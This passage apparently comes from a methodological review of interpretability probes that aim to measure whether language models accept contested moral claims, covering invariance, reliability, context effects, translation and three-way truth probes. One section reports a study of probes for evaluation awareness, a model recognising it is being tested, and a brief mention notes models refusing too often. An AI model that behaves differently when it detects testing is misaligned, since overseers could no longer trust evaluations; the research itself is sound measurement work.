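Sometimes only a few items behave differently in the two groups. *Psychometric properties of the Dresden Body Image Questionnaire* describes the usual compromise, partial invariance, which Byrne and colleagues introduced. Researchers drop the equality constraint between groups that fits the data worst, fit the model again, and repeat as needed. If four wordings of a claim work the same way for facts and morals and a fifth doesn't, researchers can still use the first four to compare facts with morals, but any comparison involving the fifth becomes less meaningful.

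Partial invariance does not help if every moral wording adds the same 0.8 to the score. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a comment on a checklist for questionnaire research, points out that invariance tests miss any outside influence that affects all items equally. We should expect such a uniform shift if moral language itself moves the score, so anchors remain necessary even when the scores pass these tests.

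### How strict to be

Psychologists disagree about how much invariance a comparison needs. Leitgöb and colleagues argue that comparing averages requires scalar invariance, and regret that only a small share of comparative studies check for it. They also review methods for approximate invariance, which tolerate small differences in intercepts and loadings. *To Check or Not to Check?* calls invariance "neither necessary nor sufficient" for validity, and asks why six questions about how people see themselves shouldn't work differently for men and women. Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, considers invariance valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison between groups.

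Sočan argues in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that comparing individuals from different groups requires more than scalar invariance. Two people with the same observed score have the same expected level of the attribute only if their groups also have the same average level and equally reliable scores. Suppose factual and moral claims both average zero, but acceptance accounts for 90% of the variance in factual scores and only 50% in moral ones. For a score of 0.6, the best estimate of acceptance is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for a factual claim and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for a moral one.

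For the meat claim, the strict view is better supported. The relaxed view is most plausible for averages over a fixed set of questions, where a few odd items have little effect. But a single error can reverse the verdict on one claim, as the wrong intercept did in the example above. A researcher who only wants to know which of two moral claims the model accepts more firmly can use a less strict standard.

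Whatever standard researchers choose, they should apply it to the probe's raw totals, before the sigmoid converts them to outputs between 0 and 1. Raising a total by 1 moves the output from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.98 only to 0.99. If clear facts score near the ends of the scale and contested moral claims near the middle, the sigmoid alone will make their loadings seem to differ. Converting scores to yes or no creates further problems. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance supports fewer comparisons for categorical answers than researchers generally believe.

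### How much of a score comes from the prompt

A score also has to be reliable, meaning that it wouldn't change much if the researcher had made other, equally reasonable choices. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats each kind of choice as a "facet" of the measurement and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from it. For a study that compares models using several prompts and several samples of test items, the generalizability coefficient is

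Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₚ/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/kn)

Here σ²ₘ is the variance due to real differences between models, σ²ₘₚ is the variance due to different prompts favoring different models, σ²ₘᵢ is the equivalent for test items, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. The study uses k prompts and n samples of items. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the choice of prompts and items had no effect on how the models compare, and researchers conventionally aim for 0.80.

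Suppose the four variances are 4, 12, 2 and 2. With one prompt and one sample of items, the coefficient is 4/20 = 0.20. Using six samples of items raises it only to 0.24, while using six prompts raises it to 0.48, because the prompt is the largest source of error.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied this theory to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers build such a probe from the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use, then score the model by how well this direction separates new examples of each. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 prompt pairs with the same task text, and tested every pair on four sizes of Qwen2.5.

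Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. For the usual study, with one prompt pair and one sample of items, the coefficient was 0.018. No number of extra items could raise it above 0.021, which implies that the variance from prompts favoring different models was about 47 times the variance between the models. Larger models seemed more aware of being tested with some prompt pairs and less aware with others. The correlation between score and size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to +0.94.

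The directions also depended on the prompts. Across ten models, two directions built from the same prompt pair but different halves of the items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different prompt pairs had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine prompt pairs if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. With the much smaller differences measured in the Qwen2.5 models, no number of pairs would bring the coefficient to 0.80. These figures come from four models in one family, and the coefficient for a single pair ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 when Noël included two more families, so the exact values are uncertain. In all three families, prompts mattered more than items.

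The study didn't test truth probes or moral claims. Noël notes that researchers build truthfulness directions in the same way, but extending the result to moral probes is an inference. The 0.018 figure probably doesn't apply to moral probes, because researchers usually train truth probes on many different statements instead of one pair of framings. A study of the meat claim also compares claims within one model, and those claims may differ from one another far more than four related models do. But a researcher who has fitted only one probe from one set of prompts can't know how much of the 0.82 depends on the choice of prompts.

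Repeating the same measurement doesn't make it much more reliable. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised a generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

### Text that comes before the claim

In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues found that even irrelevant text in the prompt can change a truth probe's score. They put a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" before a claim such as "The children are wet" and measured how much the claim's score changed. They then replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters and measured the change again. The ratio of the second change to the first should be close to zero.

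The ratio was often close to 1 for probes trained on statements without premises. One such probe on Llama-2-7B seemed to respond sensibly to school science questions. Its average score was 0.50 without premises, 0.78 after premises that supported the claim and 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. But random characters produced a ratio of 1.04. Training the probes with premises present reduced the ratios on this model to between about 0.4 and 0.8. The ratios are averages over individual claims, so claims whose scores barely changed after the relevant premise can inflate them. They don't mean that nonsense is as persuasive as evidence.

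The same study provides some support for the belief reading. When Schouten and colleagues shifted a premise's activation toward "false" in Llama-2-13B, the scores of claims that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. So the direction plays some role in how the model draws conclusions. But if an argument against eating meat raises the score for "It is wrong to eat meat", the researcher should check that an unrelated paragraph, such as one about the weather, doesn't raise it too.

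It is often unclear which context is irrelevant to a moral claim. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages, then stated the benefits of breaking the rule more explicitly, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims relatives. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the scenarios shifted in the same direction, but they responded most when the victims were relatives, whereas most models responded most to explicit benefits.

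Whether these shifts are errors depends on contested moral questions. Someone who thinks we owe more to our family will say the model was right to change its answer, because the question had changed. An impartial utilitarian will say the answer should stay the same because the number of hostages did. Nobody can say whether the attribute in the equation should have changed without taking a side. Random characters make a better first test because no moral theory treats them as a reason to change the answer.

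Rewording a moral question can also lead a model to contradict itself. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small models about the same scenario in three ways while holding the ethical theory fixed. They found contradictions in up to 78% of the comparisons, though the rate was negligible in other cases. Some of the rewordings emphasized different moral considerations, so the contradictions are not necessarily all mistakes.

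### English, Chinese and other languages

If a probe measures acceptance of a moral claim, a faithful translation should get about the same score. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, trained separate English and Chinese probes on Llama-3.1 to recognize virtues and vices from five moral foundations, then tested each probe on the other language. For care and for disloyalty, the Chinese probes tested on English were almost 30 percentage points more accurate than the English probes tested on Chinese. For sanctity as a virtue, the English probe did better by about 30 points. For several other categories, the probes' accuracies differed by less than 6 points, though in some of these both did poorly.

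Hu and colleagues suggest cultural explanations, for example that the Chinese representation of care is broader because it includes the Confucian ideal of *ren*, or benevolence. This is possible, but a classifier's accuracy also depends on its threshold. If Chinese sentences had a different intercept along the same direction, an English probe could rank them perfectly and still misclassify many. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so reporting it would help distinguish a failure of scalar invariance from a real difference in what the probes detect. These probes detect moral categories, so even perfect transfer wouldn't show that the model accepts the same claims in both languages.

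Studies of models' answers have found that rank order can stay stable while absolute scores shift. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models choices between two legitimate options that reflect different cultural values, and also gave 11 of the models a Russian version. The models' rank order stayed much the same across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, even when their absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), models answered workplace surveys in the role of real employees. Switching between Lithuanian and English moved the average answer by 0.26 scale points, although the answers in the two languages correlated at 0.889. If probe scores behave the same way, they will be better evidence that a model accepts one claim more than another than that it accepts a particular claim.

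### What went wrong with questionnaires

Researchers can get meaningless scores when they apply a scale to a new kind of subject without checking it, as with personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which might display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory that 20,993 people had also taken. Some items point toward a trait ("I worry about things") and others point away from it ("I keep my cool"). Anxious people tend to agree with the first and disagree with the second, so people's average answers to the two kinds correlated negatively, between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. The models' correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81,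 meaning that models that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with the opposite kind.

Meyer and colleagues calculate that this tendency to favor one end of the scale, whatever the question, accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. The tendency was weaker in more capable models but didn't disappear. It doesn't always favor agreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models lean toward answering "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.

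Other work suggests that the questionnaires don't measure in models what they measure in people. In *Personality Without Persons?*, differences between 244 models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores on a personality test. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variation between 50 models across 45 questionnaires, so tests meant for different traits overlap considerably. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality and concluded that researchers can't apply human tests to models without adapting them.

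Even a questionnaire designed for language models may not measure how they behave. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote items about things models actually do, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. The scales were highly reliable (Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items on a scale agree, was at least 0.93), but models' self-descriptions correlated only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of their behavior. Probes may do better because they don't rely on self-report, but a probe could also give very consistent scores that have little to do with how the model uses a moral claim.

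Meyer and colleagues' method of separating traits from response bias is also useful for probes. On the moral scale in the earlier example, with an intercept of 0.8 and a loading of 1, a claim scored 0.6 because the model leaned against it at −0.2. Suppose the claim is "It is wrong to eat meat". If the model's acceptance of "It is not wrong to eat meat" is the exact opposite, +0.2, the negation scores 1.0. Half the sum of the two scores is 0.8, the intercept. Half the difference is (0.6 − 1.0)/2 = −0.2, so the researcher can tell that the model leans against the claim without using an answer key or an anchor.

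Half the difference is the loading multiplied by the attribute, so it gives the direction of the model's view but not its strength. The method also assumes that adding "not" has no effect of its own on the score. This assumption is doubtful in early layers, where negation reversed the classifications of Poulis and colleagues' probes. A researcher can test it by scoring negated factual claims at the same layer.

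### A minimum set of variations

A study that reports probe scores for contested moral claims should vary at least the following:

| What to vary | Minimum | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The claim, its negation, and one paraphrase of each | The moral intercept, and the effect of particular words |
| Probe | Ten probes, from different factual topics and prompt framings | How much of the score depends on the probe's training |
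| Anchors | Twenty mild, uncontroversial moral claims, half of which the model rejects, and some unpopular claims that it accepts | Whether the moral scale matches the factual one |
| Preceding text | None, random characters, an unrelated paragraph, and a relevant argument | Whether the score responds to reasons or to any added text |
| Language | Two, with translations checked by a fluent speaker | Whether the claim's level and rank survive translation |
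| Control | The same probes with their training labels shuffled | What score the procedure produces without any information about truth |

These minimums are rough judgments. The minimum of ten probes is close to Noël's estimate of nine prompt pairs, though that estimate was for comparing models. The control matters because Noël found that directions built from shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for evaluation awareness.

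The researcher should combine the variations instead of changing one at a time, because a probe might handle negation well in English but badly in Chinese. Four wordings, four kinds of preceding text and two languages make 32 texts per claim, or 3,200 for 100 claims. All ten probes can use the same activations, so the extra probes add little computation.

The researcher can then calculate the generalizability coefficient with claims in place of models, to show how well the study distinguishes claims the model accepts from those it rejects. The researcher should choose the layer and how to average activations before looking at any moral scores. Noël compared 12 ways of carrying out one published procedure, all consistent with its description, and found that the choice between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

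## How to read a score near the middle

A probe can pass checks on wording, language and scale and still return 0.5 for a moral claim such as "It is wrong to have an abortion". That score has at least four possible interpretations. The most obvious is that the model is undecided. The model may also represent the claim as one that divides the public, as it does in the United States, or treat it as neither true nor false. Or the sentence may be so unlike the probe's training data that the score is uninformative.

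A score of 0.5 may not mean that the model is undecided. On the invented moral scale from the previous section, with an intercept of 0.8 and a loading of 1, a claim on which the model is undecided has a total of 0.8 and a score of 0.69. A score of 0.5 means a total of 0, so the model's acceptance is −0.8, well on the side of rejection. A researcher should correct for the intercept before asking why a score is in the middle.

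### Why different states can score the same

A linear probe returns 0.5 whenever w·x + b = 0, and very different activations can satisfy that equation. In the two-number example used to introduce probes, where w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the point halfway between the true and false averages, (1, 1.5), scores 0.5. So does (11, 21.5), which is far from both groups, because 2 × 11 − 21.5 − 0.5 = 0. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad similarly argue that a score of 0.5 from a real probe could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't tell true from false in that region, and that an uncalibrated score doesn't show which.

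A researcher can catch extreme cases by measuring how far an activation lies from those in the training set. In other cases, it helps to see how the score changes when the researcher puts a strong argument before the claim, says that the text describes the views of a different population, or rewords the claim in plain sentences like those in the training set.

| Why the score is near 0.5 | After a strong new argument | After naming another population | Across plain rewordings |
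|---|---|---|---|
| The model is uncertain | Moves toward the side argued for | Changes little | Stays near 0.5 |
| The public is divided | Changes little | Moves toward that population's view | Stays near 0.5 |
| The model treats the claim as neither true nor false | Changes little | Changes little | Stays near 0.5 |
| The text is unlike the training data | No consistent change | No consistent change | Varies widely |

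The researcher can therefore use arguments to distinguish uncertainty from a divided public or a missing truth value, and can name another population to distinguish those two from each other. For abortion, that population could be philosophers, who condemn it far less often than the American public does. Rewording the text distinguishes unfamiliar text from the other three explanations.

These predictions could be wrong, because an uncertain model might treat expert opinion as evidence and change its view when told what philosophers think. A better test would give the model an argument and say that it has changed nobody's mind. If the score still moves toward the side the argument supports, and irrelevant text doesn't move it, the probe is probably not just tracking opinion.

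### A probe with a third answer

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad think two-way probes are badly designed for such cases. Most treat truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one line, so any lack of support for a claim counts as support for its negation. They also object to probes that read only the final token.

Their alternative, sAwMIL, sorts statements into "true", "false" and "neither". They define a statement as "neither" when what the model has learned doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. To create examples of "neither", they invented names by recombining letter patterns from real ones, then checked databases and search results to make sure the names were new. This produced sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia."

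The method uses multiple-instance learning, in which the labels apply to groups of examples instead of single ones. Here each statement is a group, or "bag", of token activations. To build the detector for "true", the researchers:

1. fit a linear classifier to find tokens that distinguish the true statements from all the others;
2. keep the highest-scoring tokens, but only from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia";
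3. label those tokens positive and all other tokens negative, and fit a second linear classifier to them.

They build detectors for "false" and "neither" in the same way, then convert the three outputs into probabilities that add up to one.

The last step, conformal prediction, decides whether those probabilities are clear enough for a verdict. The researchers set aside about a fifth of the labeled statements and calculate how badly the correct label fits each one:

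misfit = [1 − (probability of the label − highest probability among the other labels)] / 2

For a new statement, the probe measures how poorly each of the three labels fits and rejects any label that fits worse than about 90% of the correct labels did. If exactly one label is left, the probe returns it as the verdict. Otherwise, it abstains.

Suppose a statement gets probabilities of 0.70 for "true", 0.10 for "false" and 0.20 for "neither", with misfits of 0.25, 0.80 and 0.75. If 30% of the correct labels had a misfit of at least 0.25, but only 4% had one of at least 0.75, only "true" remains. Now suppose the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, with misfits of 0.475, 0.525 and 0.575. If 12%, 11% and 8% of the correct labels, respectively, had misfits at least that large, "true" and "false" both remain and the probe abstains. This result is more informative than a score of 0.5 because it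 distinguishes failing to choose between "true" and "false" from choosing "neither".

On average, the surviving labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time if the new statements resemble the ones set aside. That guarantee doesn't extend to a contested moral claim, because such a claim doesn't resemble statements about cities and has no agreed correct label.

### How well it works

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The table gives the range of the Matthews correlation coefficient across models, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The two-way probe used a difference of means. The researchers counted a statement as "neither" when the conformal step did not produce exactly one verdict.

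| Method | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way probe | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.93 |
| Two-way probe with a conformal step | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| Asking the model | 0.00 to 0.82 | 0.02 to 0.52 | −0.06 to 0.35 |

The three-way probe recognized 94% to 100% of the invented statements, depending on the model and topic. The two-way probe recognized only 2% to 42% and gave most of the others a confident "true" or "false".

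Part of this advantage arises because only the three-way probe was trained on examples of "neither". A simpler three-way probe that used only the final token did nearly as well, with coefficients of 0.74 to 0.85 on medicines and 0.84 to 0.92 on word definitions. Abstentions also seem to have little effect on the coefficients. On Llama-3-8B, the full method abstained on 12% of the true city statements and 14% of the false ones, yet its coefficient was 0.99.

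Results were weaker on new topics. When the researchers trained the three-way probe on cities and tested it on medicines or word definitions, the coefficient ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Ethics differs from cities more than either of those topics does.

The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score from the "true" detector doesn't show that the model represents a claim as false. This matters for moral claims even when researchers use a different method. A researcher should report both detectors' scores for a claim such as "It is wrong to have an abortion". Steering along the "true" direction changed the models' output more than steering along the two-way probe's direction did. The researchers didn't steer along the "neither" direction, so it is unclear whether the models use that signal.

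### Why invented cities are poor stand-ins for moral disagreement

A model's training data contains nothing about Staakess but a great deal about abortion, including detailed arguments on both sides. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list contested claims among those that two-way probes handle badly. But under their definition, a claim counts as "neither" only if there is too little support for either side, and a contested moral claim may have plenty of support for both.

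The detector for "neither" may also respond mainly to strange names. A researcher could check this by testing it on "If Staakess is in Marbate, then Staakess is in Marbate." That sentence is true whatever the names mean, so a detector that still returned "neither" would be reacting to the names.

One could reasonably call the original sentence false, rather than neither true nor false, because there is no such city. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about the invented word definitions, it called 94% of them false and none of them "neither", while the probe labeled 98% of them "neither". The probe may have found knowledge that the model's answers don't reflect, or the model may have a different and defensible policy for nonsense words.

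Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as examples of things a model has no information about. They suggest more natural examples, such as statements about events that happened after the model was trained. Those would be better examples, but they still wouldn't resemble a moral dispute.

### Relabeling the third category

Training a two-way probe means assigning the "neither" statements to one of its two groups, and that choice can change how the probe classifies ordinary facts. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, using the same 16 models and a version of the same probe. They first trained the probe to separate true statements from all others. They then moved one kind of "neither" statement into the "true" group, retrained the probe and counted how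 many classifications changed.

| Statements relabeled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random activations | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

About four fifths of the changes behind the 40.6% were from "true" to "not true". The figure measures how much the probe depends on a decision about labels. It doesn't mean that 40% of the models' beliefs changed, because the models stayed the same throughout the experiment.

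Dies and colleagues attribute the difference between invented and fictional statements to familiarity. Models have read about Bikini Bottom as fiction, and the activations for statements about it form a separate group. On their distance measure, fictional city statements were 2.28 from true ones, while invented statements were 0.58 away, not much farther than false ones (0.40). Including a nearby group is more likely to rotate the probe's boundary than including a distant one.

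Group size may also have contributed. The word definitions included 3,500 invented statements and about 2,500 true ones, so relabeling the invented statements more than doubled the "true" group. But size can't explain everything, because the medical data contained similar numbers of invented and fictional statements (1,000 and 804), and relabeling the invented ones still changed nine times as many verdicts.

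Moral claims are familiar to models, so they might behave more like claims about fiction than claims about invented cities. Dies and colleagues didn't test this and leave disputed and opinion-based claims to future work. Labeling moral claims would require a philosophical decision. For example, training a probe with every moral claim marked "not true" would build error theory into it, so low scores for moral claims would be expected.

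### Models' answers to moral dilemmas

Models can also be undecided in their answers. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced the MoralChoice scenarios mentioned earlier and gave them to 28 models. In the clear scenarios, one action, such as stopping for a pedestrian, was plainly better. In the ambiguous ones, both actions were objectionable. For example, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die, and the model must choose between assisting and refusing.

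Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the two actions. They sampled ten answers per form for the ambiguous scenarios. This let them separate two kinds of indecision. Suppose one model refuses to assist in five of ten answers to every form, while another always refuses in three forms and always assists in the other three. Both refuse half the time overall, but only the first gives mixed answers to the same form.

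They measured uncertainty within each form by entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that choose one of the actions. The average entropy across forms is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. Probe scores also need to be examined one wording at a time, because ten rewordings that all score 0.5 have the same average as five that score 0 and five that score 1.

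Most models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But several of the larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences even in ambiguous scenarios, and their answers typically split about 80 to 20. Those two, another Claude model and Google's PaLM 2 all strongly preferred refusing to assist the mother. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences produced this confidence. They also recorded a probability of 0.5 whenever a model gave no valid answer to a particular form of the question, so some of the apparent uncertainty may have been refusal to answer.

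All 28 models are now obsolete, and there seems to be no direct replication of the uncertainty result on current models. Researchers have reused the scenarios for other purposes. Sauter and Schirmer used them to study context, partly because models are less likely to have memorized them than famous trolley problems. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant material to both the clear and the ambiguous scenarios.

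*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the point of view or the structure of the prompt changed whom models blamed, mostly in cases that were already borderline. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Takemoto in which models had almost deterministic preferences about dilemmas for self-driving cars, whereas people's responses were more graded. A current model could therefore be confident about a dilemma that divides people and still change its answer when someone rearranges the prompt.

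### Uncertainty is not the absence of a fact

Steady uncertainty about assisted suicide doesn't show that a model represents the question as having no answer. A moral realist can be uncertain about the same question because she thinks it has a right answer but can't tell what it is.

A two-way probe could return 0.5 for any of three different views of a moral claim. An undecided realist might give 0.5 to "true", 0.5 to "false" and 0 to "neither". Someone convinced that there is no fact of the matter would give 0, 0 and 1. Someone unsure about both ethics and metaethics might give 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

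The three-way probe doesn't fully solve this problem, because its "neither" means the model lacks information. A model can also lack information about a claim that is plainly false, like the earlier one about Bissau. A researcher would need positive evidence to show that a model represents the absence of a fact. For instance, the model might accept "There is no fact about whether assisted suicide is wrong", draw the appropriate conclusions from it, and stop treating new arguments as reasons to think assisted suicide is or isn't wrong.

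### A matched test set

To compare the four explanations, a researcher could write groups of statements that share a subject and are as similar as possible in length, grammar and word frequency. One group might look like this:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Settled | "Chickens lay eggs" |
| Unknown | "The number of chickens alive today is even" |
| Vague | "A chicken that weighs two kilograms is heavy" |
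| Invented, factual | "A brelk is a kind of torvid" |
| Invented, moral | "It is wrong to eat brelk" |
| Contested, moral | "It is wrong to eat chicken" |
| Agreed, moral | "It is wrong to torture chickens for fun" |

A hundred such groups would give each percentage a standard error of at most 5 points. The contested claims should include some that split the public evenly and some that most people reject. The researcher should also score every statement's negation. The invented moral statements help separate the effect of strange names from the effect of moral language.

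Each explanation of the middling moral scores then predicts a different pattern:

- **Uncertainty.** Contested moral claims should behave like unknown ones. A good argument should move a moral score, just as an exact count of the world's chickens would move the score for "even".
- **A divided public.** Only claims that split the public evenly should score near the middle. Claims that most people reject should score low, even when the model's own answers to them are undecided.
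- **No truth value.** Contested moral claims should behave like vague ones, if the model treats vague claims as neither true nor false. Just as weighing the chicken more precisely doesn't settle whether it is heavy, further arguments should leave the moral scores where they are.
- **Unfamiliar text.** Agreed moral claims should score as erratically as contested ones, and the activations for both should lie far from the training data. Adding some agreed moral claims to the training set should noticeably change the contested scores.

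The vague statements are the least secure comparison, because a model that fits the epistemic account of vagueness would treat them as unknown. The agreed moral claims also need care, because if the model treats no moral claim as true or false, "It is wrong to torture chickens for fun" should score near the middle too. Its score should stay there across rewordings, however.

The researcher should look for these patterns in each claim before averaging the scores. A model could be uncertain about eating chicken, treat a question about etiquette as having no answer, and have firm views about abortion. An average of 0.5 across a hundred moral claims could come from fifty that score near 0 and fifty that score near 1.
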